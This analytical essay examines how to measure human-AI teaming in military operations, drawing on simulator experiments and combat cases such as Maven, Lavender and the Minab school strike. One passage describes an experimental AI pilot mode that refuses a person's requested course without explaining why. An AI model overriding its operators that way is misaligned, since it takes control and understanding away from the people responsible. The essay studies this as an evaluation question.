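In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues kept the measures separate. At Georgia Tech, 27 people, most with no flying experience, sat in a mock aircraft cabin and carried out maritime surveillance missions while an AI pilot flew. Each completed eight missions, covering two levels of difficulty and four AI behaviors. The easier missions had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the harder ones had 20 ships at 15 knots and a more complicated search pattern.

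Almost all the measures varied with mission difficulty. Participants answered 61 percent of awareness questions correctly in the harder missions, compared with 79 percent in the easier ones. They also rated mental demand 9.9 points higher and frustration 13.1 points higher in the harder missions. Those missions took longer, and the aircraft suffered more damage. Only heart rate variability showed no clear relationship with difficulty.

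The measures gave much less consistent results for the AI's behavior. Mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly between the four behaviors, but frustration and awareness did. Frustration was highest in a mode where the AI could refuse a requested course without explaining why. Yet participants rated their own performance highest in this mode, and in the easier missions it also produced the best awareness scores. Agbeyibor and colleagues still interpret their results as supporting their prediction that this mode would lower awareness and perceived performance.

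An overall workload score could easily have hidden the frustration, which is only one of six ratings. Evaluators of AI aids usually compare designs on the same mission, so they are more likely to see measures disagree like this than agree as they did when the number of ships doubled.

Participants' trust and awareness did not predict their mission results. Each person answered only eight awareness questions, one pass-or-fail question per mission, so the experiment could easily have missed a real relationship. Mental demand correlated with total mission time at 0.37. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but a correlation of that size among 27 people would give about 0.06. Agbeyibor and colleagues must have used more than 27 data points or made an error.

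Measures can diverge even without an AI. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) had 35 people classify ships as friendly, uncertain or suspect, to provide a baseline for a future AI aid. Accuracy was 77 percent in a blockade scenario and 85 percent in a search-and-rescue scenario. Workload, confidence and situation awareness did not differ significantly between scenarios. The average awareness score was highest, at 67 percent, in the blockade scenario, where accuracy was lowest. The awareness questions were true-or-false, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

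The researchers wanted scenarios with similar demands so that they could attribute later changes to the aid. An eight-point gap in accuracy between scenarios is large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a useful aid, so they will have to keep varying which scenario people complete with the aid and which without it.

### Army pilots and a disputed display

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most heavily instrumented of these experiments. At the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, 24 qualified Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once on a computer: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a moving target and managing fuel. When a model's estimate of a pilot's workload crossed a threshold, software could take over a task. In some sessions the software only suggested a takeover and the pilot decided (a voluntary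 handoff), and in others it took over by itself (a forced handoff). The display either showed or hid the software's workload estimates and thresholds.

| Average | Hidden, forced | Hidden, voluntary | Shown, forced | Shown, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
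| SAGAT, understanding | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAGAT, projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| SART, self-rated understanding | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

Average NASA-TLX scores stayed within 2.3 points of each other, while radio scores varied by 36. Pilots' ratings of their own understanding also changed little, although their answers to factual questions changed a great deal. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* found closer agreement between self-ratings and factual questions. Skilled operators scored higher than beginners on both SAGAT (79.25 against 71.5), which uses factual questions, and SART (23.3 against 17.43), which uses self-ratings. Perhaps people are better at judging how well they know a job than at judging which display keeps them informed.

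Vogl and colleagues conclude that showing the software's reasoning raised workload and reduced awareness, and they recommend hiding it by default during operations. Their averages don't fit this conclusion well. Multitasking efficiency was higher with the reasoning shown, and projection was much higher, though the paper's text reports the opposite for projection. In the table, only the SAGAT understanding score was clearly better with the reasoning hidden. Pilots also looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks more often when it was hidden, which the researchers count as a sign of better awareness.

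The conflict may come from how the researchers combined measures. They first reduced ten workload measures to seven components using principal components analysis, which finds patterns of scores that vary together. This method doesn't determine whether a high score on a component is good or bad, so an analyst can read a combined score backward. Designers shouldn't adopt the recommendation until the researchers have resolved the conflict.

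The case for voluntary handoffs looks stronger, because pilots understood more with them on both displays. But one understanding question was which tasks the software had taken over, and pilots who had made that decision themselves had an advantage in answering it. One projection question was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which a pilot could answer without knowing anything about the fuel or the radio.

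### Trust, reliance and results

*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) measured people's trust while they worked. Most of the researchers came from CAE, a simulation and training company, and the lead researcher also worked with the Air Force Research Laboratory. Twenty-eight participants used four or eight drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Software suggested routes, which alternated between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants pressed keys to raise or lower a trust rating from 1 to 5.

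Trust matched behavior fairly well. When participants reported high trust, they more often accepted routes without reading them, and when they did read the suggestions, they accepted good routes more often than poor ones. But trust had no meaningful correlation with mission performance. Workload and performance agreed only in part. With eight drones, participants found 83 percent of the survivors, down from 91 percent with four. Their average effort rating rose from 51 to 57, but the increase was not quite statistically significant. The share of survivors who received supplies didn't change significantly, and neither did trust. The eight-drone missions also covered about twice the area with the same number of survivors, so the search was harder for reasons other than the number of drones.

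A follow-up, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), had 14 military pilots and 14 novices direct four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defenses in an F-16 simulator. Software estimated whether each of five signals came from a real target or a decoy. Participants' trust ratings during the mission averaged 3.8 out of 5 when most of the advice was good and 2.4 when most of it was bad. These ratings again had no significant correlation with performance, but scores on a trust questionnaire after the mission correlated significantly with correct identifications, at 0.41.

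That correlation is weak evidence that trust improves performance. Good advice makes people both more accurate and more trusting, so accuracy and trust would correlate across missions even if trust had no effect. Participants also received reports during the mission on whether they had identified targets correctly, and good reports may have led them to rate the software more highly.

Scielzo and Lin also used the percentage of recommendations that participants followed as a measure of effectiveness. Like an override rate, this percentage doesn't reflect whether the advice was right, so a participant who accepts every recommendation scores 100. NASA-TLX ratings correlated negatively with identification accuracy in only one of the four missions. The researchers suspect that their extra task, avoiding hostile boats, wasn't demanding enough.

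People can adjust their trust correctly and still perform badly. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman asked participants to check truck assignments from software whose accuracy ranged from 100 down to 40 percent, as a stand-in for military route planning. Participants trusted the less accurate software less, but their checking was worse whenever the software was imperfect. The researchers suggest that wrong recommendations may have anchored people's judgment. A simpler possibility is that approving a perfect plan is easier than finding the errors in a flawed one. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could give another group the same flawed plans without attributing them to software, or have that group plan from scratch.

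In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, people also made reasonably well-calibrated use of an aid that marked possible targets. At times of day when they were alert, the aid didn't improve their detection or classification of targets. As they tired, their detection with the aid didn't decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A trial that measured only reliance would have missed both the lack of benefit when people were alert and the misplaced confidence when they were tired.

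### More automation and less awareness

The best-known trade-off in this field is between routine performance and coping when automation fails. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues found that as automation took over more of a task, people performed better in normal conditions and their workload tended to fall, but they lost situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went from analyzing information to choosing or carrying out actions.

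Newer experiments mostly support the routine benefits of automation. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people who guided a swarm through a more automated interface rated their workload at an average of 9.7 on a 21-point scale, compared with 11.9 for those who steered it more directly. The paper warns that short, game-like trials can bring workload ratings closer together even when performance differs. *Teammates Instead of Tools* found that people supervising several drones identified fewer targets under manual control than when the software acted either with their consent or unless they vetoed it.

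The evidence on awareness is more mixed. In the harder Georgia Tech missions, awareness was best when the AI proposed a new search pattern and waited for the person to accept or reject it. The Army pilots also understood more when they controlled the handoffs. Both results suggest people can keep track of a situation if they still have to make decisions, but neither experiment tested whether they could take over after a sudden failure.

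An evaluator can test recovery by making the AI fail late in a mission, after a long period of good performance, and recording how long the crew takes to notice and regain control. Only the first failure is a fair test, because the crew will be watching for the next one, so measuring recovery requires many participants. If 28 participants were split evenly between two designs, and 11 of 14 noticed the failure with one design and seven of 14 with the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

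Averages can also make the trade-off look better than it is. If an aid saves 10 seconds on each routine decision and adds 60 seconds whenever it fails, average decision time improves as long as the aid fails in fewer than one decision in seven. But the average gives the same weight to an extra minute on a quiet patrol, which may do no harm, and an extra minute with a missile approaching, which could be fatal.

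### The cost of checking

Checking recommendations can improve reliance, but it takes time from other work. In the tornado missions, participants read 81 percent of the sets of recommendations before responding. The software didn't update its suggested routes as the drone moved, so a participant who accepted a route after studying it sent the drone back to where it had been when the route was calculated. Longer checks therefore wasted more flying time.

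Evaluators can report how much checking time a crew spends per error caught. If 100 recommendations include 10 wrong ones, and a compulsory 20-second check of each recommendation catches eight of them, the crew spends just over four minutes per error caught. If the crew checks only the 30 recommendations about which the software is least certain, and these include five of the errors, it catches four at the same success rate and spends two and a half minutes on each. Selective checking takes less time per error caught, but six errors get through instead of two. Which policy is better depends on how much harm an error does and what else the crew needs to do.

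*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes making this choice automatically for sailors who monitor cyber alerts on a submarine. Software would estimate the crew's workload from data the submarine already records. For example, more than 15 nearby vessels, or three maneuvers in the past hour, would indicate a high load. When the load is high, the AI would handle more of the routine alerts and leave only the riskiest for the sailor.

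This could save a crew's attention when they most need it, but Conklin and colleagues recognize that it could also teach sailors to approve whatever the AI shows them. They would therefore record every alert the AI handled alone and require people to review a sample. They have not yet tested whether the submarine's data predict how well people review alerts. For future trials, they suggest measuring missed intrusions, the time spent on each alert, and whether reliance is appropriate. They also suggest measuring the catch rate per unit of human capacity. This has the same weakness as team cognitive efficiency, because it would rise if sailors caught slightly fewer intrusions with much less effort.

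### When measures interfere with each other

Recording several measures at once also changes the mission. The Army pilots had to rate their workload every 30 seconds, or about 20 times in a ten-minute session, and SAGAT questions interrupted the same sessions. Giving the ratings may have added to the workload the pilots reported.

In the tornado missions, participants often ignored the trust prompts until a researcher reminded them aloud. Hartzler and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders may have added an unknown amount of workload. Evaluators can use an ignored prompt as a sign of a busy moment, but only if they record the omission instead of pressing for an answer. As with SPAM, participants may answer mainly in quieter moments.

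Evaluators can reduce the interference by using different probes in different missions and recording some missions only through automatic logs. But then they can't compare measures such as awareness and trust within a single mission.

### One score, a profile or minimum levels

Evaluators with several measures can combine them into one composite score, report them side by side as a profile, or require a minimum level on each. These invented results for three aids show how the choice matters. To calculate the composite, the evaluator gives the best aid on each measure 100 points, the worst 0, and the third a score in proportion to where its result falls between them, then averages each aid's points across the measures.

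| Invented result | Aid A | Aid B | Aid C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to decision | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Awareness questions correct | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60% | 25% | 20% |
| Composite, equal weights | 50 | 63 | 50 |
| Composite, time counted twice | 60 | 57 | 40 |

With equal weights, aid B wins, and A and C tie although they have opposite strengths. Counting time twice puts A first. If C were dropped from the trial, A and B would tie at 50 each with equal weights, even though neither had changed. A composite is useful when someone has to rank many designs, but the people responsible for the mission should choose the weights, and the scale should have fixed end points rather than the best and worst results in the sample.

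A profile avoids these problems because it leaves the measures in their original units. A reader can see that A is fast and that its crews accept most of its wrong advice. A profile can also include measures of the team as a whole. *Team Metrics* (van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Dutch aerospace center NLR and its partners, argues that forces made up of many people and machines need distributed measures of teaming, coordination and readiness. For a team controlling several drones, one such measure might be how quickly an overloaded operator can hand a drone to a colleague. But a profile doesn't establish which aid is better overall, and readers who disagree about priorities can each find a measure that supports the aid they prefer.

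Setting a minimum standard for each measure prevents a strong result on one from offsetting a dangerously weak result on another. If the mission requires an average decision time of 45 seconds or less, at least 65 percent of awareness questions answered correctly and no more than 30 percent of wrong advice accepted, only B passes. These standards have to be based on mission conditions, such as how long a target stays in view. Workload is the hardest measure to set a standard for, because the NASA-TLX has no agreed score for overload. An evaluator could instead require crews to keep responding promptly to a secondary task.

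A small trial can easily wrongly pass or fail an aid. Suppose crews see 20 wrong recommendations and fail if they accept more than six. Crews that truly accept 25 percent of such advice still have about a 21 percent chance of failing, while those that truly accept 40 percent have a 25 percent chance of passing. Evaluators should therefore report the uncertainty around each result and test more cases when the uncertainty range includes the pass threshold.

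The most defensible approach is to set minimum standards for avoiding failures that the mission can't tolerate, then compare the profiles of the aids that meet them. As with decision deadlines, the evaluator and commander should agree on these standards before the trial.

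## Mission outcomes and evidence from combat operations

Military planners separate measures of performance, which record whether a team did its task well, from measures of effectiveness, which record whether the task helped the mission. They do this because a crew can meet every standard in a simulator and still contribute little to the war. If an air force bombs a bridge to cut off enemy troops, performance is whether the bombs hit the bridge, and effectiveness is whether fewer supplies reached the troops. Even if the bombs destroy the bridge, the same amount of supplies may get through if the enemy has ferries.

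### Counting what a mission achieved

| Outcome | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives achieved | Importance points for objectives achieved ÷ points for all objectives | Leaders can redefine the objectives afterward |
| Loss-exchange ratio | Enemy losses ÷ own losses | It ignores the size of each force |
| Targets engaged in the usable window | Targets engaged before they move or fire ÷ targets that appeared | Nobody may know how many appeared |
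| Friendly-fire rate | Attacks on friendly units ÷ encounters with friendly units | Harmless encounters often go unrecorded |
| Civilian harm per strike | Civilians killed or injured ÷ strikes | Extra strikes on empty buildings lower it |

Engaging targets in the usable window is strictly a measure of performance, but it is how a faster decision is most likely to affect the mission.

A loss-exchange ratio can improve even when the mission goes worse. Suppose 20 vehicles defend a town against 40. Without an AI aid, the defenders lose 10 vehicles and destroy 30, a ratio of 3. With the aid, they lose 4 and destroy 16, a ratio of 4. The ratio also improves when losses are measured as a share of each force. Without the aid, the enemy loses 75 percent of its vehicles and the defenders lose 50 percent, a ratio of 1.5. With it, they lose 40 and 20 percent, a ratio of 2. But with the aid, 24 attackers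 are still moving toward the town instead of 10. If the defenders' job was to hold the town, they may have done better without the aid.

### Why outcomes are hard to read

Mission outcomes matter most because they are the reason for measuring anything else, including workload. But they also depend on weather, luck and the enemy. Once an AI aid starts finding launchers, for example, the enemy may hide them or put out decoys.

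The most serious harms are also rare. Suppose one strike in 1,000 hits the wrong building and kills many civilians. A unit that carries out 500 strikes has a 61 percent chance of seeing no such disaster, so a clean record is weak evidence about its methods. If an aid halved the rate to one in 2,000, an evaluator would need about 47,000 strikes with the aid and 47,000 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level.

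Combat operations seldom allow a comparison with unaided teams, because commanders will not switch off a useful system for long enough to make one. The closest substitutes are software outages and gradual rollouts, in which some units receive the software months before others. Both comparisons can be biased, because outages may coincide with enemy attacks and the first units to receive the software may be the best trained.

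### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about AI and military staffing is that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says more carefully that the corps had shown it could match the performance of the 2003 cell for urgent targets with roughly 20 people in its own cell, whereas the older cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members."

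The figure of 20 counts the people in the cell, while the figure of 2,000 appears to include everyone who supported it. A comparable count for the corps would add the people outside the cell who supplied its imagery and maintained its software. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. Some of their work was one-time development, but developers were also revising the software in 90-day cycles.

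The 2003 cell worked against a real enemy, while the corps demonstrated Maven in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco doesn't define the performance that the corps matched. The general in charge judged progress by "the efficiency of targeting," a measure of performance.

Later accounts exaggerate the claim. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, write that the work "had required" 2,000 people. Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco's paper, write that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. But 100 is the ratio of 2,000 staff to 20, and a cell that matches an older cell's performance with fewer people has not become 100 times faster.

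A test the corps described in 2021 is better evidence because it included people working without the aid. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's AI targeting work, presented the results at an online event covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

| | Reported accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 44% | – |
| People alone | About 85% | More than 320 minutes |
| People shown where to look by the AI | More than 95% | About one hour |

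Analysts and the AI together did better than either alone and worked about five times faster than analysts alone. The report calls the 44 percent figure "precision," which in machine learning means the share of flagged objects that are real targets. If O'Callaghan meant it that way, more than half of the AI's flags were wrong and the analysts caught nearly all of these errors, so they did not over-rely on the AI.

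Precision doesn't count the targets that the software failed to flag, however. Analysts no longer searched 700 square kilometers of imagery themselves, so they could easily have missed a launcher outside the places the AI pointed to. O'Callaghan also didn't say how many analysts or images were involved, and he was describing a program that he ran. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, gave Maven a "C," according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

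Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike one. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If all 20 people in a cell did nothing but make decisions, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The software probably saves labor, since it replaces a lot of manual searching and message passing. The size of the saving depends on who is counted, and none of these figures are evidence that the corps would win a battle it would otherwise have lost.

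### Speed in the Iran war

On March 11, 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, wrote in a post that AI tools can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds." He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In the post, he didn't name the processes or say how the times were measured. Software might match a weapon to a target in seconds while the decision to strike still takes an hour. The fastest times in the DASH trials were likewise for generating options.

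The outcome evidence offered with these claims is mostly about volume. O'Connor (2026) reports in a Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that US forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked entering the effectively blockaded Strait of Hormuz.

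Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. That criticism of the leaders is fair, but it isn't evidence that the software failed. Commanders wanted the software to help find and strike targets, and it did. The war might have gone worse without it, or much the same, but we can't tell which because there is no comparable war fought without it.

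Outcomes between targets struck and victory would be more useful evidence. If a group of strikes was meant to reopen the strait, an evaluator could track how many tankers passed through each week and how many were attacked. Insurance rates and Iranian decisions would also affect these figures, but the figures would measure the objective more directly than a count of strikes.

US intelligence already has a procedure for assessing the effects of a strike. Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, describes a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two cover basic questions such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission, so this is the stage that measures effectiveness.

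An assessment can also be unwelcome. In 2025 a third-stage assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency found that US strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting President Trump. The finding angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost the job. Analysts who remember this may hesitate to report that a fast campaign achieved little, and evaluators who rely on their assessments have to allow for that reluctance.

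### Approval times in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that early in the Gaza war officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person an AI system called Lavender had flagged as a target. They mainly checked that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military disputed this account and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

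Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the account of decisions made in seconds was "likely incorrect," citing reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. But both explanations could be true, since commanders could set a low standard of proof and also permit quick approvals. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without logs of what each officer saw and did.

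Even an accurate figure of 20 seconds would not by itself show over-reliance. The approval might be the last of several checks, after someone else has done the slow work. Approval times also leave out rejections, which may take longer. And an officer who approves everything above a confidence level set by commanders is following policy, even if the policy is reckless.

Evaluators need to know how many wrong nominations the check catches. Suppose 10 of 100 nominations are wrong, two of them because a woman was misidentified as a male fighter. An officer who checks only the target's sex can do so perfectly in 20 seconds and will still approve the other eight. A second officer who spends 20 minutes rereading each faulty file may approve all 10.

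If a proper check requires watching three minutes of drone video, an officer who took 20 seconds could not have done it in that time, but the evaluator still has to find out whether anyone else did.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Air Force Times. The building had been inside the base's compound until it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016.

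The New York Times (2026) and other outlets reported in March that early findings from the Pentagon's inquiry pointed to US responsibility and old data. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but nobody saw the note because computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN's sources said senior commanders, rushing to supply targets, also bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date.

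A UN fact-finding mission, quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had gone astray. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Planners could have aimed at the building believing that it belonged to the base.

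Accounts of AI's role in the strike have changed. In March, investigators were examining whether AI or other data tools were to blame, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working from old information. By the fall, Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor summarizes media reports that also listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. The US military used Maven in the campaign, but no published official finding shows what the software contributed to this strike or what the people approving it saw.

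RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defense institute, attributes the strike to human rather than machine error, because people failed to keep the intelligence current. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility but less helpful for measurement. If software recommends a site from an old record and a reviewer checks it against the same record, they will agree and both be wrong. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, but CNN's report of ignored warnings suggests that at least some commanders did have one.

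The strike would count as a success by several of the usual measures. If the UN mission is right, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and the number of targets struck rose by one. An evaluator who checked identifications against the target list, rather than against what was on the ground, would score the identification as correct.

The third stage of the damage assessment might have helped explain the error, but nobody had ordered it by early July, according to CNN. One US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, but another source said the two could have run at the same time. Central Command also restricted access to the investigators' interviews, although they might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks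 the answer afterward, because a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI tools can't tell whether they are helping.

### Two older cases

Records from a single disaster can show which member of the team had the right information, although they can't give an error rate. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output.

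The US Navy's investigation found that the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and sending a military one. Some of them may therefore have misread or misheard the information rather than seen it and disbelieved it. The case is at least as much a failure of perception, the first level of situation awareness in Endsley's model, as an example of algorithm aversion, which is how Kahn and colleagues treat it. In a simulator, a SAGAT question about whether the aircraft was climbing or descending could have revealed the error.

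The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A crew that distrusts a reliable system needs evidence that it is reliable, whereas a crew that misreads a display needs a better display or fewer simultaneous tasks. The Vincennes crew did have other tasks, since the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

Fifteen years later, crews of the Patriot air-defense system made the opposite mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they shot down the British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that operators had learned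 to trust the system's software.

The task force also noted that Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one friendly sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have been right about friendly aircraft 99.98 percent of the time but still produced about eight false missile detections, almost as many as the number of real missiles engaged. The true figures would depend on how many sorties passed near a battery.

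A reader might conclude from the Vincennes case alone that crews should trust the computer more, and from the Patriot losses alone that they should trust it less. Neither case shows how often crews accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice without incident. To find that out, a military would need to log ordinary engagements and near misses as carefully as disasters.

### Target counts and restraint

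A count of targets struck is a poor measure of success because an abandoned shed adds as much to the total as a command post. The count is tempting to use because it is easy to collect and rises with effort, but a staff judged by it has a reason to strike whatever is easiest to find and to add less valuable targets when the list runs short. Even at a constant error rate, more strikes mean more mistakes.

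Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, both legal scholars, argue that the number of strikes would be a problem even if every strike were lawful. The laws of war don't require armed forces to strike every lawful target. Forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and attack everything they were allowed to. When software supplies far more targets, that practical limit weakens, and forces can destroy much more without breaking the law. Shereshevsky and Shany expect this to matter most where the two sides hate each other and commanders have little wish to hold back.

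The remedies Shereshevsky discusses include presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, and allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether states in such wars would destroy much less without the software.

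The case for speed is also strong. A missile launcher that escapes because approval took an hour may fire on a city. In the standard 72-hour US process for planning air strikes, staff lock the list of targets 36 hours before aircraft fly, and later additions can disrupt the whole schedule. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that software could rework the schedule quickly, and that automating artillery resupply could leave staff more time to review plans. They also point out that slow, human-run processes have produced terrible mistakes, such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

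Speed matters much less when the target is a building that has stood for years. The benefit also depends on whether commanders use the time saved to check more carefully or to strike more often. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves warn that leaders may underestimate how much time and how many people good judgment requires. Evaluators can tell how commanders used the time by recording review time per target and the number of strikes. They could also record restraint by logging the lawful targets that commanders chose not to strike, and why.
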